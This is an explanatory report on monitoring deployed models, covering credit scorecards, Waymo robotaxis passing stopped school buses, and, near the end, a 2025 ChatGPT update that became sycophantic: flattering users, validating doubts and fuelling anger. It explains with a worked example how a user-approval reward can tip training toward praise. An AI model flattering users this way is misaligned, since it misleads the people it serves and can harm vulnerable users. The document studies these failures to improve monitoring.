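A high value can also come from a change in what an input means. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender then checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every file, and many people's scores get worse although their risk hasn't changed. Banks therefore calculate the index for each input as well as for the score. This also helps when two inputs shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. Calculating more indices leads to more false alarms, as with repeated tests in hospitals.

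### Early arrears and the final count

Early arrears are a partial label for default, because a borrower who is 30 days late after four months hasn't defaulted but is more likely to do so than one who has paid on time. Suppose that, in past years, 200 of every 10,000 borrowers were at least 30 days late within six months of borrowing, and 500 defaulted within a year. If 280 of this year's borrowers are that late within six months, the bank might expect about 700 defaults.

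Banks should compare loans of the same age. If a bank with 10,000 loans has 400 in arrears and then grants another 10,000, its arrears rate immediately falls from 4% to 2%, because nobody has had time to miss a payment on the new loans. The forecast also assumes that late borrowers go on to default as often as they used to. The share who default changes if the bank becomes more generous with extensions, or if a technical fault in collecting payments makes many of them late.

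When the outcomes arrive, the bank compares them with the predictions, which supervisors call back-testing. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommends doing this at intervals that match the forecast, so a bank should judge a 12-month prediction by 12-month outcomes. If the model predicted 500 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 560 occurred, the difference would be nearly three standard errors, assuming that borrowers default independently. Often they don't, because a recession can put many of them out of work at once. The real margin of error is therefore wider, and a single bad year is weak evidence that the model has lost its ability to rank borrowers.

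### Payment holidays during COVID-19

During the pandemic, governments and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, which made both early arrears and recorded defaults unreliable. The US CARES Act of March 2020 required lenders that granted a postponement to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. The government also suspended payments on the federal student loans it held, and the suspended payments appeared on credit reports as if borrowers had made them.

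Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but missed payments stayed out of credit reports for another year. The share of student debt reported as at least 90 days late then jumped from under 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 8% in early 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Many of the late borrowers had fallen behind earlier, so a bank that scored one of them for a car loan in 2024 would have seen a credit history without the missed payments.

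Payment holidays can distort a bank's own labels too. Suppose a model predicts 50 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, and 50 do run out of money, but the bank grants payment holidays to 30 of them. It records 20 defaults, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of 2.5. If the bank recalibrates the model to the recorded defaults, the predictions will be far too low for borrowers who don't get payment holidays.

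Some of the 30 will find work and repay everything, however, so it would be wrong to treat them all as hidden defaults. For those who repay, the payment holiday prevented a default, much as treatment can prevent the sepsis that a model predicted. Others will default once the holiday ends. The bank can't tell the two groups apart until later, so it should record payment holidays as a separate outcome and be wary of retraining on data from those years. The 2011 guidance contains a related warning that risk estimates can become too optimistic when economic conditions are good.

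### Applicants who never get a loan

An applicant whom the bank turns down can't repay or default, so the bank never gets a label for her. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and the model is wrong about two groups of 500 applicants:

| | Predicted risk | Real risk | Decision | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15% | 4% | Refuse | Nothing |
| Group B | 4% | 15% | Approve | 75 defaults instead of 20 |

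The bank will notice the error in group B within a year or so, because it loses money. It may never notice the error in group A, although 480 of those 500 people would have repaid. Retraining on the bank's own loans won't help much, because group A isn't in the data. A lender's model can therefore be very well calibrated for its borrowers while wrongly refusing the same kind of applicant year after year.

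Some monitoring methods are designed to exclude these people. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a proposal to drop groups that fail a minimum requirement for credit from the stability test, because the model's accuracy for them is "only of academic interest" and doesn't affect profits. That is reasonable if the requirement is sound, but if it isn't, the bank turns away good customers, who go without a loan.

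Lenders have several ways to make up for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The cheapest is reject inference, in which analysts assign these applicants the outcomes they would probably have had. For example, they might give a refused applicant the same default rate as approved applicants with the same score. But this assumes that a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, which is what the bank needs to find out.

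A second way is to buy data from a credit bureau on whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These outcomes are real, but they cover only applicants who got a loan elsewhere. Those applicants may also have paid higher interest, which makes default more likely.

The most reliable way to check a model's predictions for refused applicants is to approve some of them at random. Suppose a bank would normally turn down 3,000 people a year, with an average predicted default risk of 20%, and it lends to a random 150 of them. If the model is right, about 30 will default. If only 15 do, the result is about three standard errors below the prediction, and the bank has good evidence that it is refusing too many people.

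The objection to lending to applicants below the cut-off is that a default harms the borrower as well as the bank, since it damages her credit record and may leave her with debts she can't pay. She has asked for the loan, unlike a patient whose sepsis alert a hospital withholds, but she may not know that the bank expects her to struggle. Making only small loans to applicants just below the cut-off would limit the harm. But the bank wouldn't learn about applicants with much lower scores, and the model may be most wrong about those among them with unusual histories.

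### Overrides, validation and escalation

Loan officers sometimes approve applicants below the cut-off, which bankers call a low-side override, or refuse applicants above it, a high-side override. If borrowers approved through low-side overrides default less often than their scores predict, the officers probably know something that the model doesn't take into account. But this is weak evidence about the applicants who were refused, because the officers picked the ones who seemed most promising. High-side overrides produce no outcomes, so an officer who wrongly refuses good customers is as hard to detect as a model that does so.

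A bank can respond to a warning by raising its cut-off score, without changing the model. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the US agency that insures bank deposits, notes that each bank sets its cut-off scores to suit the risk it is willing to take. Suppose the PSI has reached 0.23, early arrears are up by 40%, and an analyst traces both changes to applicants from a new price-comparison website. The bank could require a higher score from those applicants while it waits for outcomes. This limits its losses, but the bank will never learn whether the additional people it refuses would have repaid.

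Whether anyone acts on monitoring results depends on who has the authority. The 2011 guidance relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. In the version the FDIC (2024) publishes, validators generally should not be the model's developers or have a stake in its approval. They should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to more senior people. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they are fixed. If outcomes consistently fall outside the acceptable range, the bank should redevelop the model.

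This independence matters because, as the guidance explains, people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them, and may take good outcomes for the bank as evidence that the model is safe. For example, a sales team that earns bonuses for new loans has little reason to complain about scores that are too generous.

These rules specify who may act on a bad result, which many hospital staff could not say. They are less helpful with wrongful refusals, because even a fully independent validator can lack the outcomes needed to show that a refusal was wrong.

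### US guidance since April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of SR 11-7's principles but leaves more to each bank.

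| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with assets over $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Generally people who neither developed nor use the model | Quality of the review matters more than who reports to whom |
| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences" | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
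| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

(The FDIC had adopted the older guidance only in 2017, with a threshold of $1 billion, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.)

The new guidance also states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. This flexibility has some justification, because a yearly review of a minor model at a small bank may cost more than it saves. But a faulty scorecard can lead a bank with $5 billion in assets to refuse people just as wrongly as one with $500 billion. The narrower definition of model risk also fits refusals poorly, since most of the harm falls on the applicant. Other laws give applicants some protection. US lenders, for instance, must give reasons when they refuse credit, which can help an applicant spot an error in her file.

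The guidance still covers machine-learning scorecards, because it applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to take actions on their own). A language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision falls outside it. The bank still has to manage that model's risk, but it chooses the controls itself.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. The framework uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers of risk, based on what could happen if a system fails and how independently it acts. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

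The framework addresses a weakness in the banks' routine. As with medical devices built on another company's language model, a supplier's update can change how the system behaves, so last year's defaults may be of little use in judging the version in use today. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may not be enough for these systems. The OCC suggests limits on what the systems may do, ways to shut them down, and human reviewers with enough time and authority to reject a decision. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

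### How well banks follow the rules

Little public evidence shows how well US banks monitor their scorecards, because supervisors keep most examination findings confidential. Formal enforcement orders may become public, but they usually concern banks with serious problems, so those banks aren't a fair sample.

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of the models that 65 large banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. Its corrections raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Although the banks had their own validators, they had been treating their assets as less risky than supervisors thought justified.

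Those results don't transfer directly to the scorecards banks use to decide who gets a loan. A bank benefits when its capital model underestimates risk, because it can hold less capital, but it loses money when a scorecard does the same. Banks therefore have a stronger incentive to catch that error in a scorecard. They have much less incentive to look for creditworthy people among the applicants they refused.

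## Robotaxis passing stopped school buses

When a driverless taxi passes a school bus that is letting children off, a camera on the bus can record the mistake as it happens, whereas a bank can wait two years to learn that a loan was a mistake. In Austin, Texas, bus cameras recorded 24 such passes between August 2025 and mid-January 2026 by cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. During those months Waymo found a cause, updated every car and filed a recall, but its cars passed more buses afterwards.

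### Who noticed

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta, Georgia, on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and past its extended stop arm. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists only that incident, but the agency thought earlier ones were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

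The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to look through its own recordings. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that its bus drivers had reported nothing. But all 519 of the district's buses had carried cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera system flags possible violations, staff at BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide whether to fine the car's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo.

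Illegal passes of school buses were easier to monitor than a sepsis model. Passing a bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every US state, so nobody had to choose a threshold or wait for a diagnosis. One video shows the whole event. Waymo didn't control the cameras, so it couldn't decide which events counted. Even so, somebody had to look for a pattern, because Waymo's 24 citations were about 0.3% of the more than 7,000 that Pickford said the district had issued for passing its buses.

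Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own "field monitoring". The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but Waymo doesn't name the city, so the two may or may not be the same event. In October, Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses.

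The company therefore had a signal at about the same time as the public. It is unclear whether that signal would have led to a recall without the videos. On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident and how it checks that its cars obey the signals on buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### Finding the cause

In its recall report, Waymo traces the fault to a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and after the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

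This is a specific explanation that engineers can test, but it doesn't fit all the reported cases. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, and May was before the release. Austin's recordings start in the first week of classes, in August, when few cars could have had the new software. The different counts also suggest more than one cause:

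| Who counted | What they counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations that it linked to the fault | September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 passings | August 19 to November 14, 2025 |
| Austin school district | 24 passings | August 19, 2025 to January 12, 2026 |
| Atlanta's schools | 9 passings | May 2025 to January 2026 |

In a case from January 12, 2026, at least part of the cause was different. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the event from video. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car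 drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did five cars with human drivers.

In this case the car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. No change to how the software treats priority vehicles would have prevented that. A better fix might have been to keep the car stopped while its cameras detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered, though a false detection could then leave the car stuck in traffic.

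### The repair and the request to stop driving

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled update. The company installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. Releasing software in stages is sensible because any fault in the new version would at first affect only some of the cars.

But because Waymo installed the updates in stages, the first evidence was hard to interpret. On November 5, Waymo wrote to the school district about the updates, and the district understood that they were already in place. On November 20, the district replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that there had been five further violations since that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". In one of them, a Waymo car passed the bus while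 a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The last of the five was on November 14, three days before the installation was complete, so some or all of those cars may still have had the old software. The five cases therefore don't show that the repair had failed, though Waymo's letter had given the district too much confidence in it.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

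There is a reasonable argument for refusing. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road for eight hours a day would send some passengers back to more dangerous cars. But Waymo could have taken a smaller step than the district asked for, such as keeping its cars off streets with bus stops during those hours. It accepted temporary limits in a 2026 recall over cars that might drive into floodwater, tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps while it was still developing the remedy (NHTSA, 2026). A temporary limit around school buses would also have been justified, at least until there was some evidence that the new software worked.

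On November 24, a week after the update had reached the whole fleet, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo by email whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5 and filed it on December 10. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so none had to go to a garage. When it announced the recall, the company said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

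### Did the repair work?

By then a camera had recorded another passing, on December 1. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. The NTSB reports another on January 14, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one on March 25. That makes at least seven passings in Austin after the update was complete.

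Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and the district's statement that the problem continued can both be true. Before the update, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. Seven violations in the roughly 15 school weeks between November 17 and March 25 is about one every two weeks, so the rate fell by around two thirds, but the violations didn't stop. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, though the calculation assumes that all the later cases became public and that the number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses stayed about the same.

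A few weeks without a violation would not have proved much either. If violations occur at random at an average of 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in one week is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. The chance of seeing none in two weeks is still about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below one violation every ten weeks, the district would need about 30 school weeks without one, which is most of a school year.

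Waymo could have used its own recordings to learn more quickly whether the new software worked. It could have run the software in simulation on every encounter in which a car had passed a bus, and checked that the car now waited. During the staged release, it could have compared cars with the old and new software, counting illegal passings and every time a car started to move while a stop arm was out. Those events should be more common than citations, so a difference would show up sooner. The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the release but doesn't describe it, and it gives no figures for how the cars behaved afterwards.

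The district also helped Waymo with testing in early December by providing seven buses and a parking lot, according to School Transportation News. Waymo brought two cars for four hours to collect data on different light patterns. Such a test can show whether a car recognises the lights on different makes of bus, but it doesn't reproduce traffic behind the car or the pressure on a remote assistant to clear the road. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test.

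As of late 2026, the federal government has not yet determined whether the repair worked. On November 6, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

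NHTSA's finding is surprising because in Austin, 19 violations came before the update was complete and only seven are known to have come after. The agency must be counting other incidents, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own records. It has kept the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI failures. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. For example, if there were 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 40 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have dropped from 3.3 to 1.1.

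Waymo's claim about citations is encouraging but incomplete. There were about 20 school weeks between late March and early November. If the cameras recorded no violations in that time, the rate in Austin is probably below 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of what it was in autumn 2025. But a car gets a citation only if the bus has a camera and somebody reviews the video, so some cars could have passed stopped buses without being cited.

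The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, was also still open in November. The agency expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

### The federal crash-reporting order

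NHTSA found out about the Atlanta incident from the media because Waymo had no duty to report it. The agency's main source of data on automated vehicles is Standing General Order 2021-01, which it issued in June 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It also covers the more serious crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance, in which a person must still supervise the driving. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed some of the rules:

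| Event | Before June 2025 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in a crash with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Driverless car in a minor crash | Monthly report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Car with driver assistance towed away, with none of the other consequences in the first row | Report within one day | No report |
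| Traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The extra days probably make little difference to finding patterns, and they may give companies time to send more accurate reports. Dropping minor crashes loses more information, since a series of minor collisions can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

The system treats a crash differently. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency opened an investigation within a week of the crash. In Austin, where no car touched a child, the cameras recorded 19 violations over three months, and none required a crash report.

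A reporting requirement would be more useful if it covered only a short list of serious, unambiguous violations, which could include passing a stopped school bus, ignoring a lowered railway barrier and driving the wrong way down a street. Requiring companies to report every traffic violation would be impractical, because cars break minor rules all the time and people would disagree about many of the cases. Companies would also have to report how often their cars encountered each situation on the list. Without that number, the reports couldn't show how often the cars fail in those situations, just as medical incident reports can't show how often a device fails.

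### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The crash order doesn't collect mileage either, so its data alone can't show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. To find out, researchers divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the human crash rate in the same area.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but that figure is less precise because there were few such crashes. In its statement on the school bus recall, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software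 Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo similarly claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", which is about 92% fewer.

The human crash rate is harder to establish because people don't report every crash to the police, while a robotaxi operator has to report even fairly small ones. Researchers therefore adjust the human figure upwards. Suppose the police record two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi fleet has one. The fleet looks 50% safer. But if people fail to report a third of their injury crashes, the real human rate is three per million miles and the fleet is 67% safer. The result therefore depends partly on an estimate of unreported crashes.

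Researchers also disagree about which human drivers robotaxis should be compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Critics argue that a robotaxi should be at least as good as a sober, attentive driver, or a professional one. The average is the right comparison for estimating how injuries in a city would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving. It is less suitable for deciding whether a robotaxi drives competently, because being safer than a group that includes drunk drivers would not be enough to qualify a person for a taxi license.

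Robotaxis are also new, while many human drivers have older cars without automatic braking. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. However, most of the large comparisons involve Waymo's own staff, and outsiders depend on the company for its mileage.

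Before a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But this estimate seems to assume that the human driver would have been going as fast as the Waymo car when the child appeared. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might already have been going slower. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools, including their speed.

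Deaths are too rare for any of these studies to establish how the death rate of robotaxis compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025.

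### How a safe fleet can repeat the same mistake

Waymo's good crash record is consistent with its violations in Austin, because none of the known passings caused a collision and so none affected the crash rate. Even if a few had, the effect would have been hard to see. At 1.5 a week, there would be 54 violations in a 36-week school year. If one in 1,000 led to an injury, Austin could expect one injured child about every 18 years. If a national fleet drove 100 million miles a year and had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, it would have 80 injury crashes a year from all causes, too many for the Austin injuries to make a noticeable difference.

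The fault matters because the risk grows with the number of robotaxis, and the victims would be children who rely on cars to stop. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA. Such deaths are too rare for a regulator to rely on them to identify dangerous cars. Violations provide a much earlier warning, and a company can correct them while keeping a good overall record.

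Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars were better than human drivers around school buses, and mentioned that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Pickford countered that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. Neither figure shows whether the cars are better, because there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, and one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does.

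Suppose that drivers illegally pass one in every 300 stopped buses they meet, and that a driver who has been cited meets ten more that semester. Even if the citation changed nothing, the driver would have a 97% chance of not getting another. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that people learn from a fine. The fall in violations after the district installed its cameras, from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000, is better evidence.

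A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo has said publicly that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car.

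## Two chatbot failures in 2025 that standard measurements missed

One video can show that a robotaxi wrongly passed a stopped school bus, but it is often unclear what counts as a mistake by a chatbot, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, worse while their usual tests still gave good results. The companies' own accounts are the main evidence for both cases.

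### ChatGPT becomes too agreeable

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is dangerous for someone who believes that strangers are reading her thoughts.

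Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff tracked early use and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

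Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy.

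Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about its tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the A/B test was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The original decision had some justification, because the testers hadn't identified a specific fault and a company that cancelled every release over a vague feeling would release very little. But OpenAI should already have had a test for sycophancy, and the testers' unease was a reason to run it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

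### When a rating becomes a training target

The user ratings that made the update look good may have helped cause the fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

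Suppose a user asks about a business plan that has a serious flaw, and that training scores each response by

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight on user approval. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Quality | Approval | Score if *w* = 0.2 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

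Once *w* passes 0.5, training favours praise. If the developer then runs an A/B test and counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, approval rises from 60% to 90%, and the new version looks like a success. The test can't reveal the fault because it uses the same measure that caused the fault. Radiologists' reports have a similar weakness as labels when the radiologists saw the AI's answer before writing them.

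It's unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings.

A developer can protect itself by keeping at least one measure out of training. For example, it could submit the same flawed business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and check whether the chatbot criticizes the user's version more mildly. OpenAI first responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people tire of. It would help less with a user who has come to depend on the chatbot and stays satisfied for months.

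User ratings are worth keeping, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI kept them but changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming responses had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). These allegations are not court findings, and the April 2025 update probably doesn't account for all of the cases because it was in use for less than a week.

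A later, more trivial incident gives better evidence of how a reward can spread a fault. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked the model's verbal habits, and a researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

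The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. This was a diffuse failure, since a single mention of a goblin is harmless and only the total was strange. Staff could count the mentions with a word search, but that method wouldn't work for excessive agreement because no single word identifies it.

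### Three faults in Claude at once

Anthropic's failure in August and September 2025 had nothing to do with rewards. The model itself was the same, but faults in the systems that run it lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three of them:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
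| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 until a fix that began on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | Not published |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 for Haiku, to September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

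The wrong servers were ones Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers greatly increased the number of ordinary requests sent to them. The corrupted text came from a wrong setting that made unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words) look probable. An English answer could contain Thai characters, and code could contain obvious errors.

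The compiler fault was the hardest to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random from the most probable. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was the most probable, and sometimes that token dropped out. Anthropic had patched one version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision and removed the patch, thinking it was no longer needed. But the patch had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

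### Why a small percentage of requests affected many users

In an early notice, Anthropic said that the faults affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It added in the later post-mortem that about 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, while requests were being misrouted had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who makes 45 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30).

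But once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users make 100 requests each and 800 of the 100,000 requests are misrouted. If these are scattered at random, about 550 users get one or two bad answers each. If they come in runs of 20, only 40 users are affected, but a fifth of their requests go wrong. In both cases, 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. A monitor that also counted bad answers per user would show whether the errors were an occasional nuisance or made the tool unusable for some people.

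### What the tests and the complaints showed

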